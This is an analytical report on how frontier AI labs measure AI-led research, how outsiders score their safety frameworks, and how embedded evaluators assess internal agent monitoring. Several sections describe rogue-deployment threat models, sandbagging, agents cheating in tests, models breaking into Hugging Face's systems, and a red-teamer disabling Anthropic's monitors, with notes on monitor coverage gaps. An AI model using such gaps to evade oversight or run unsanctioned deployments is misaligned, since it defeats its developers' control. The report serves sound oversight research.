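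Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The obvious check is to have people rate a random sample of the records, including work the model rated at every level, without seeing the model's ratings.

Anthropic used a narrower check earlier, for the Opus 4.6 system card, to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The second part of Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* recounts that an older Claude model graded 1,000 random transcripts and a researcher looked at the ones it had flagged. This would catch false alarms but not any sandbagging the grader missed, because the researcher read only flagged transcripts.

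Even perfect ratings would not show how much human work Claude had taken over. In the 2025 study, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. If Claude leads one of a team's 100 tasks and then takes on 34 small extra jobs that nobody had time for, its share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134), while people still lead the same 99 tasks. Anthropic's rise probably also reflects better models, but a reader would need to know whether the index counts tasks or hours, and how it weights an important experiment against a minor repair.

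The word "leads" can also suggest more than the definition does, since a model can lead a task that a supervisor then has to correct. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch's work differs from developing AI models, so the result doesn't contradict the index, but it is a reason not to equate leading 26% of the work with replacing 26% of the staff.

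Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other labs could reproduce the index, with outsiders validating the results. That validation would be essential for comparing companies, because if each lab used its own model to rate its own records, one lab might score higher only because its model gave higher ratings to similar work.

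### Monitoring 30,000 agents

The other September figures are closer to everyday safety work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000.

A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. Around 50 of the most urgent reach a person. The system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, so it must examine roughly 50 to 100 million a week, and people see about one in every one to two million.

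Automatic review is unavoidable on this scale. But a low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of the harmful actions they try. Anthropic could find out which by planting harmful actions, as in the proposed test of human reviewers, and by checking some of the 21,000 blocked actions for false alarms.

Anthropic also estimated that, in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for research driven by AI. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than computers. A news report, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6% to 12% as going to safety monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work.

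### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities.

Anthropic's index estimates how much work AI leads, whereas OpenAI's milestone concerns what AI is able to do. A lab might have a capable system that its staff rarely use, or might let a weaker one lead many easy tasks, so the claims cannot be used to tell which company has automated more of its research.

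According to Help Net Security (September 2026), more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Because this figure covers only successes, it is weak evidence of how often an agent can finish a task without help. In a hypothetical case where agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 40, 22 of them with help, they finish only 18 of the 100 unaided.

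OpenAI has also published a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's models predict the next piece of text in data kept out of their training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. These scores are decent evidence about the pace of progress, although outsiders would need the same data to check them. They don't show whether people or AI systems were responsible for the improvement.

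### Automated researchers and human researchers

An experiment can test AI's research ability more directly than a survey or a rating of work records. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which automated researchers and 28 human researchers tried to mitigate model behavior that developers did not intend. The experiment is especially relevant here because the AI systems were doing safety work themselves. Anthropic does not call the experiment a direct comparison between people and AI.

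A direct comparison between AI agents and people would need to give both the same problems, information and scoring, and a fair allowance of time and computing power. A fair allowance is hard to define because an agent can run many experiments overnight and a person cannot. Giving both the same number of hours favours the agents, but limiting the agents to a human pace removes one of their main advantages.

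The scoring must also be hard to exploit. Agents that can see their score after every attempt may find a method that works on the test and little else. Testing the finished methods on new models and new failures would reduce this risk for both groups.

In an earlier experiment from April, which The Next Web also covers, agents scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%. Having 28 human researchers instead of two greatly reduces the effect of one unusual person on the result, but it doesn't make the conditions equal.

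### Which way a company's interests pull

A company's measurements of its own AI research may be biased in its favor, but the likely direction of that bias depends on what each figure is for. A high productivity figure helps sell a coding agent, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome the 50% gain its staff reported. When it assessed Opus 4.6, a low estimate was more convenient, because a finding that the model could replace researchers would have called for stronger safeguards.

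Some of the figures are credible partly because they are unflattering. A company that wants a reputation for safety gains little from reporting that 6% of its research computing power goes to safety work. The 26% figure is harder to interpret because it could alarm the public, but it also advertises Claude and supports the case for slowing AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made days earlier.

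Insiders can examine unreleased models, failed experiments and the records behind a summary, and can ask a colleague what an ambiguous answer meant, while outsiders mostly get just the summary. Even METR, which saw internal evidence for its November assessment, could publish only part of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say that important evidence was missing.

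The company's reason is plausible, but Anthropic could publish much of what readers need without revealing how it trains a model. Examples include the anonymous distribution of answers to a staff survey, how closely human and AI ratings agreed, and the share of planted attacks that its monitor caught. It has already published the questionnaire from its 2025 staff study, so another lab could ask its own employees the same questions, preferably without collecting their names.

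## Scoring AI companies' published safety promises

Anthropic chose which of its internal figures to publish, and outsiders have to take most of them on trust. But outsiders can check what a company has promised, because safety frameworks are public. Several groups now score companies by comparing these documents with a list of criteria. The scores help regulators, investors and journalists who don't have time to read a dozen frameworks, but they depend heavily on which criteria the raters choose and how they weight them.

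### From documents to a score

The researchers first write criteria, such as "an outside auditor checks the company's safety tests". They collect public documents up to a fixed date and have raters score every company on every criterion, preferably with a quotation to support each score. After checking how well the raters agree, they combine the scores, usually as a weighted average:

overall score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

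Each s is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and they can decide which company comes first. Here is an invented example:

| | Testing | Governance | Overall with equal weights | Overall with 30% testing, 70% governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| Company B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 47 |

The companies tie when testing gets about 43% of the weight. Someone who thinks tests matter little if managers can ignore the results would reasonably prefer the second weighting. Equal weighting is also a choice, because its effect depends on how the researchers divide the criteria. If they split governance into three criteria and left testing as one, equal weights would give governance 75% of the total.

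The other weak point is the raters. Cohen's kappa counts only exact matches, which is too crude for scores on a scale, since a disagreement between 25 and 50 matters less than one between 0 and 75. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average gap between two raters' scores, and D_e is the average gap if their scores were paired at random. Suppose three raters score one company on four criteria:

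| Criterion | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Monitoring | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Audits | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Governance | 75 | 50 | 0 |

Rater 1 matches each of the others exactly on two criteria, so ordinary kappa is 0.33 for both pairs. Weighted kappa is 0.5 for raters 1 and 2, but −0.2 for raters 1 and 3, which is worse than chance. Both kinds of kappa are informative only if the raters worked separately, because if they discussed the documents first, one may have persuaded the other.

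### What 12 safety frameworks promise

The most detailed scoring project comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% for a practice its framework doesn't mention, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary account. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than a firm commitment such as "we will".

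The criteria belong to four equally weighted dimensions:

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all 12 | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
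| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The last column is a fairer target because it shows how a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on each criterion. Such a company would score three times the median.

None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk nobody has thought of yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

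Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on the weight given to governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each. The division between the top two companies and the rest depends much less on the weights.

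One researcher gave the first scores for three dimensions and a second gave them for governance. Two others reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably caught careless mistakes, but it doesn't show how often independent raters would agree, and the team's account of its method includes no kappa. Some scores look debatable. Cohere said it left out the risk of AI systems replicating themselves because research on the subject was immature, yet it scored no more than 10% for justifying exclusions. Stelling and colleagues published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so a sceptic could rescore a random sample of the 780 without looking at the original marks.

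SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. The team discloses this, but a rater from outside SaferAI would have been better for that framework. People who helped write a framework are likely to find in it what they think a good one needs.

The results are very close to SaferAI's ratings from July 2025, but the same organisation produced both sets, so the match is not independent confirmation. The July ratings were 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI, according to a news article reproduced on Longterm Wiki.

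Ratings by others differ more. AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and other documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI used all public documents in its first ratings, in 2024. It later counted only frameworks, because large companies publish more and because a description of one past test is not a promise to repeat it. This makes sense for a study of promises, but it makes the study less informative about what the companies do.

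### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, which contain 37 indicators. Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

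| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

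OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by 0.02. Suppose four experts graded each of the six domains. If one expert had graded OpenAI one step higher (about 0.3 points) in one domain, its overall score would have risen by 0.3 / (4 × 6) = 0.0125. Two such changes would have kept it at a C+, so the letter grades alone can make the decline look more meaningful than it is.

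The institute keeps the individual grades confidential. This may make the experts more candid, but readers can't tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed on Meta's D+ or some gave it a B and others an F. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it gives the experts more evidence and because taking part is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, though a company could reject that policy and still test its models well.

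Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The institute added two indicators for this edition, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so the drop could mean that it became less careful or only that it disclosed less.

The safety-frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although the institute's experts did the grading. If SaferAI overlooked an important practice, both projects could miss it. The experts' discretion also produces some odd results. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− despite having no published framework, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek works under the same regulation and got an F. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), experts had praised several practices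 that Chinese law requires. Giving credit for these makes sense, but it means a safety score partly reflects where a company has its headquarters.

Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, objects that the criteria don't suit its approach, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. Mistral has a point about some practices, since a company can't monitor or switch off copies on other people's computers. But it could still publish a framework, and testing before release matters more when nobody can recall the model.

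### Voluntary commitments to the White House

Researchers have also scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House, which the first companies signed in 2023. They used 30 indicators to check for public evidence that each company had kept its commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%, and on five at least one scored zero. Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tended to score higher. The forum's members include large AI developers with more staff to document their work, so the scores don't show that membership made companies more careful.

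OpenAI's 83% here is compatible with its 33% from SaferAI because the White House commitments were fairly modest, while SaferAI borrowed its standard from nuclear power and aviation. A percentage from one of these projects means little without its criteria, and percentages from different projects are not comparable.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a newer four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. Researchers could score the signatories now and again in a year to help separate new practices from ones the companies already had.

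### Plans for a model that resists control

Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, scored fewer companies on fewer points. In August 2026 it used public material to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on six practices from its own standard. The practices include monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, pausing them after repeated problems, and having outsiders check the safeguards.

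The main one is a containment plan for a model that tries to escape human control. The company should decide in advance which permissions to withdraw, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down completely.

OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). The company had no formal public plan, but it had paused work several times after safety incidents and described what had to happen before work resumed. These reasons all concern containment, so the score may cover only containment. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic and Meta scored lowest on whether they had published a containment plan.

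Three of the companies responded:

- OpenAI said it had a process for restricting permissions, pausing work or taking a model offline, and that it had used it.
- Google said the assessment did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan.
- Meta pointed to its existing system for assessing risks and would not say whether it had such a plan.

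Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, linked OpenAI's better grade to the incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Afterwards, the company published more about how it isolates misbehaving models. OpenAI therefore got credit partly because it had an emergency to respond to, and a company without one would have less to show even if its plan were just as good. Still, a procedure that staff have used in a real emergency is better evidence than one they have only written down.

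### Promising a safeguard, using it and making it work

If a company promises to monitor its AI agents, a rater can confirm that it made the promise by reading its published safety framework. Checking whether the company keeps the promise requires examining logs or talking to staff. Testing whether the monitoring works requires planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches.

Scoring companies on their documents can easily favor the wrong one. Suppose one company promises ten safeguards but uses only six, of which four work. Another promises five of those ten but uses eight, of which six work. A rater checking each company's promises against the list of ten would give the first company 100% and the second 50%, although the second has more working safeguards.

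Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether companies followed their frameworks, and that a company could score well for having danger thresholds even if it set them too high to be useful. Companies can also fail to do what they intend, as Anthropic did when its bioweapon filters were off on its contractor platforms.

The AI Safety Index mixes all three kinds of evidence. Its frameworks domain covers promises, its risk-assessment domain covers tests that companies report having done, and another domain includes models' results on safety benchmarks. So two companies with the same average could have very different problems. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that even a good score for governance or disclosure doesn't show how well a model resists attack in a particular product.

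Readers can also draw conclusions that the ratings don't support. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* concludes from Guidelight's report that the industry's approach to incidents is both under-resourced and largely undocumented. The report supports only the claim about documentation, because Guidelight examined what companies publish, not how many people or how much money they devote to handling incidents.

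The scores would be a reasonable shortcut if companies with better documents also tended to have better safeguards. Stelling and colleagues assume this when they suggest that higher scores could mean a substantial improvement in safety, but they don't test it. Testing it would be difficult with 12 companies. The correlation between document scores and an independent measure of safety would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a test could easily miss a moderate link.

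### Safeguards that companies keep to themselves

Google's complaint applies to every score that uses only public documents. If a company has an excellent containment plan but doesn't publish it, a rater will treat the company as if it had none.

Companies have security reasons for some of this secrecy, but they also have a legal one, according to Lily Li, a lawyer cited by Inc. Russia. If a company breaks a very specific public promise, customers could sue it for deceptive advertising. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, adds a fine of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Companies' lawyers therefore have the most reason to delete the specific promises that earn higher scores from raters.

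The raters reply that they can't check unpublished safeguards. If they gave credit for them, every company would claim to have them, and those that publish theirs would gain nothing. Stelling and colleagues add that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so leaving one out of a framework is a fault even if the company follows it internally.

That reply is convincing if the score measures how much assurance a company gives the public. It is much weaker if people read the score as an estimate of how safe the company is, because a missing document is poor evidence of a missing safeguard. Raters could avoid this confusion by marking undisclosed practices as unknown. If a company's documents confirm four practices out of ten, rule out one and don't mention the other five, the raters could report that it follows between 40% and 90% of them, rather than scoring it 40%. A trusted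 outsider with access to the company could narrow the range without publishing the details.

Google and Meta's silence is also harder to defend than secrecy about the details, because they could have said they had a containment plan without revealing what was in it.

### Whether xAI broke its own framework

Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a company that did not keep its promises. xAI said in its framework that it would share its evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card.

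The framework was still a draft, and xAI did not release the final version until August. The company could argue that a draft describes what it is considering, not what it has promised. But if the draft did not count, xAI released a frontier model without any safety framework in force, which is hardly better. The accusation seems fair as a criticism of xAI's conduct, but weaker as a claim that the company broke a binding commitment.

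The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version. It may have done so for a good technical reason, such as the tests being too easy to indicate real danger, or because Grok 4 had crossed them. Outsiders can't tell which without a record of what changed and why, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies often revise their frameworks without one.

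The same problem affects promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models become too dangerous. Raters can lower a company's score for deleting a pledge, but they can't then penalize the company for breaking it.

A missing model card is an unusually easy breach to spot, as was the missing risk discussion that a critic of Anthropic complained about. If a company skipped a test it had promised to run, outsiders would probably never know. SB 53 was not in force when xAI released Grok 4, and it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Regulators could at least require companies to keep every version of their frameworks public, and could judge each model by the version in force when it was released.

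## Outside evaluators working inside frontier labs

Evaluators working inside a company can check some practices that raters who rely on public documents have to mark as unknown. AI companies have let outsiders test their models for years, and in 2026 several also told outsiders how they use and monitor AI internally. OpenAI and Anthropic began to admit embedded evaluators that year. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its staff, documents or systems. Their reports are the closest thing to fieldwork at a frontier lab. But the company decides who is admitted, what they see and sometimes what they may publish, so readers need to know the terms of access to judge the findings.

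### Four companies over four weeks

The broadest assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. The process had five steps:

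1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
2. The companies supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have the rest redacted or made anonymous.
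5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor edits, but they had no right to approve the text.

METR released the report on 19 May. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust. In a later progress report, METR specified that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

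The evidence came partly from METR's own tests and partly from the companies:

| Question | METR's own evidence | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Could agents do harm? | Benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff use agents |
| Would they try? | Cheating by agents in METR's tests | Incidents reported privately, training incentives, the companies' own red teaming |
| Would safeguards stop them? | Tests of models without written reasoning, and one researcher's work inside Anthropic | How monitoring works, model architecture, statements about training |

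METR also used public sources such as system cards. It relied least on the companies for the first question. Its tests suggested that agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. That weakness is a good reason to doubt that the agents could have hidden a large rogue deployment.

The answer to the third question depended more on what the companies said. METR found that the models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably work, but only if the reasoning is honest. The companies said they had not intentionally trained models to make their reasoning look legible. A model might still have learned to do so by accident, and ruling that out would require searching the training records. A company can also be mistaken about its own systems,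 as Anthropic was that February when it overlooked its contractor platforms.

METR's one direct test of the safeguards was at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent several weeks playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if those had been monitored too. A model would have to do much of that thinking in its chain of thought, so METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models. This conclusion seems reasonable for Anthropic, but it is harder to extend to Google, Meta and OpenAI because METR had not done the same exercise there.

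### What the companies could keep out

Any company could leave the pilot without explanation until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. This creates a selection bias, because a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It says it removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, but that the report notes every omission important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, although it is unusually candid about what influenced that judgement. It needs good relationships with the companies, and it says this affected both the silent exit and how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly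 defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers learn that internal agents in general could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not which company would have been most likely to catch it. By contrast, raters of safety frameworks can rank companies but see only public documents.

### Why METR assessed companies instead of models

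Most outside assessments examine one model at the time of its release. That timing makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, who don't have access until then, but much less sense if the danger is a rogue deployment, because a company's staff may use a model for months before its release.

Suppose a company starts using a model internally in January and releases it in June. An assessment at release would come too late to prevent any harm the model did inside the company during those five months. If the company never releases the model, there may be no assessment. The risk also depends on what permissions the agents have, who checks their work and how well the monitors function. All of these can change while the model stays the same.

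METR (2025) had therefore planned to assess each company as an entity, at regular intervals, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. But a period can be over before anyone reads about it. The first report came out nine weeks after the period it covered, and METR only tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A company that installed a much more capable model in April could go more than half a year without another assessment. A shorter check whenever a company gives agents new permissions would help cover the gap.

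### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, tried a narrower but deeper arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

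METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

Code and documents are much better evidence than a questionnaire. If an engineer says the monitor reads every command, a researcher with access to the code can check whether that is true. The conversations may have been less revealing than the documents, however, because an engineer might well hesitate to complain about a manager while an escort was nearby.

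The exercise also produced an estimate that 75% to 94% of relevant internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. This range measures coverage, the share of agents' activity that the system was in a position to examine. It doesn't measure how often the system recognised misbehaviour in that activity. For that, a reader also needs a detection rate:

share of harmful actions caught = coverage × share of covered harmful actions detected

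If the monitor recognised 80% of the harmful actions it covered (an invented figure), it would catch 60% to 75% of all harmful actions. Even a perfect monitor would catch only 75% to 94%. These calculations assume that harmful actions are as common in covered traffic as elsewhere. An agent trying to avoid attention would look for the uncovered traffic, which would lower the share caught.

At the low end of the range, 75% coverage, 25% of the traffic goes unmonitored, about four times the 6% that goes unmonitored at 94% coverage. A company can also raise its coverage by deciding that some activity isn't "relevant".

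Still, a rough figure for coverage is more useful than a promise to monitor agents. Anthropic's count of blocked actions doesn't show coverage, because it cannot include agent activity that the monitor never saw. The OpenAI figure goes out of date quickly, however, because the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

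OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise. Everyone else got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't disclose those redactions independently, as evaluators could in some earlier evaluations. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold details that could help someone defeat its monitors, but that reason applies less to a list of the types of finding missing from the summary.

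### Who decides what evaluators publish

Evaluators have gained more control over their reports since 2025, though unevenly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed how the company had tested whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. METR (2025) discloses that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no such right over the public report.

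In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having lab employees observe evaluators at work. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

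Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. This partly confirms the anonymous account. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is hard to reconcile with the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions independently, unless OpenAI had changed its practice by then or considered the pilot an exception.

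A week later Anthropic set out the terms of METR's access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

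The exclusion of architecture could matter more than it seems. METR's Frontier Risk Report used information about architecture to argue that the models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a future design allowed more hidden reasoning, an evaluator who didn't know about it might trust the written reasoning too much. Anthropic could reduce this problem by answering a narrow question about hidden reasoning while keeping the rest of the design secret.

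Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had earlier named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the partnership was still at an early stage in mid-October. Anthropic says it wants to build a working relationship before it gives up control. That is understandable, but an evaluator hoping to move up a tier has a reason to avoid upsetting the company in its first report.

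The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Company's control over publication | What evaluators can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of gpt-oss testing, 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text | Disclosed the approval requirement |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approved its own non-public information, not the report | METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
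| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Broad summary only, with redactions | Could not disclose them independently |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Must approve publication | Depends on Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Narrow redactions, no veto | Can challenge them publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Redactions of confidential information | Can explain how they affect the conclusions |

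The right to mention a redaction is valuable even when the redaction is justified. Without it, readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic might have assumed they were seeing all the evidence.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR's *Featured Research* page says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units used to measure model usage). According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own its shares or take its money. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone else must then pay for a team that may spend months in an office. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer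 scientist at Brown University, says that evaluators need "a viable business model".

Evaluators can have commercial interests of their own. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Its *About Apollo* page advertises Watcher, the company's tool for monitoring coding agents. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, a sensible rule that doesn't address Apollo's own interests. A seller of monitoring tools could gain from finding a lab's monitors inadequate, or from pleasing a lab that might become a customer. There is no evidence that either incentive has affected Apollo's work.

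An evaluator that refuses all payment still depends on the AI company to invite it back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators face "a lopsided power dynamic" because there are no uniform rules. METR has admitted that relationships affected its own choices, which is better evidence of this imbalance than outsiders' suspicions because METR had nothing to gain by admitting it. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that asks for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A legal right of access would go further, since a company could no longer punish a critical report by ending the evaluator's access.

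### OpenAI's four agreements in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcement at length, give the details:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods |
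| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour after training | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

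Goodfire's work resembles a technical service more than an audit. OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz mentions, but Goodfire reportedly declined to sell.

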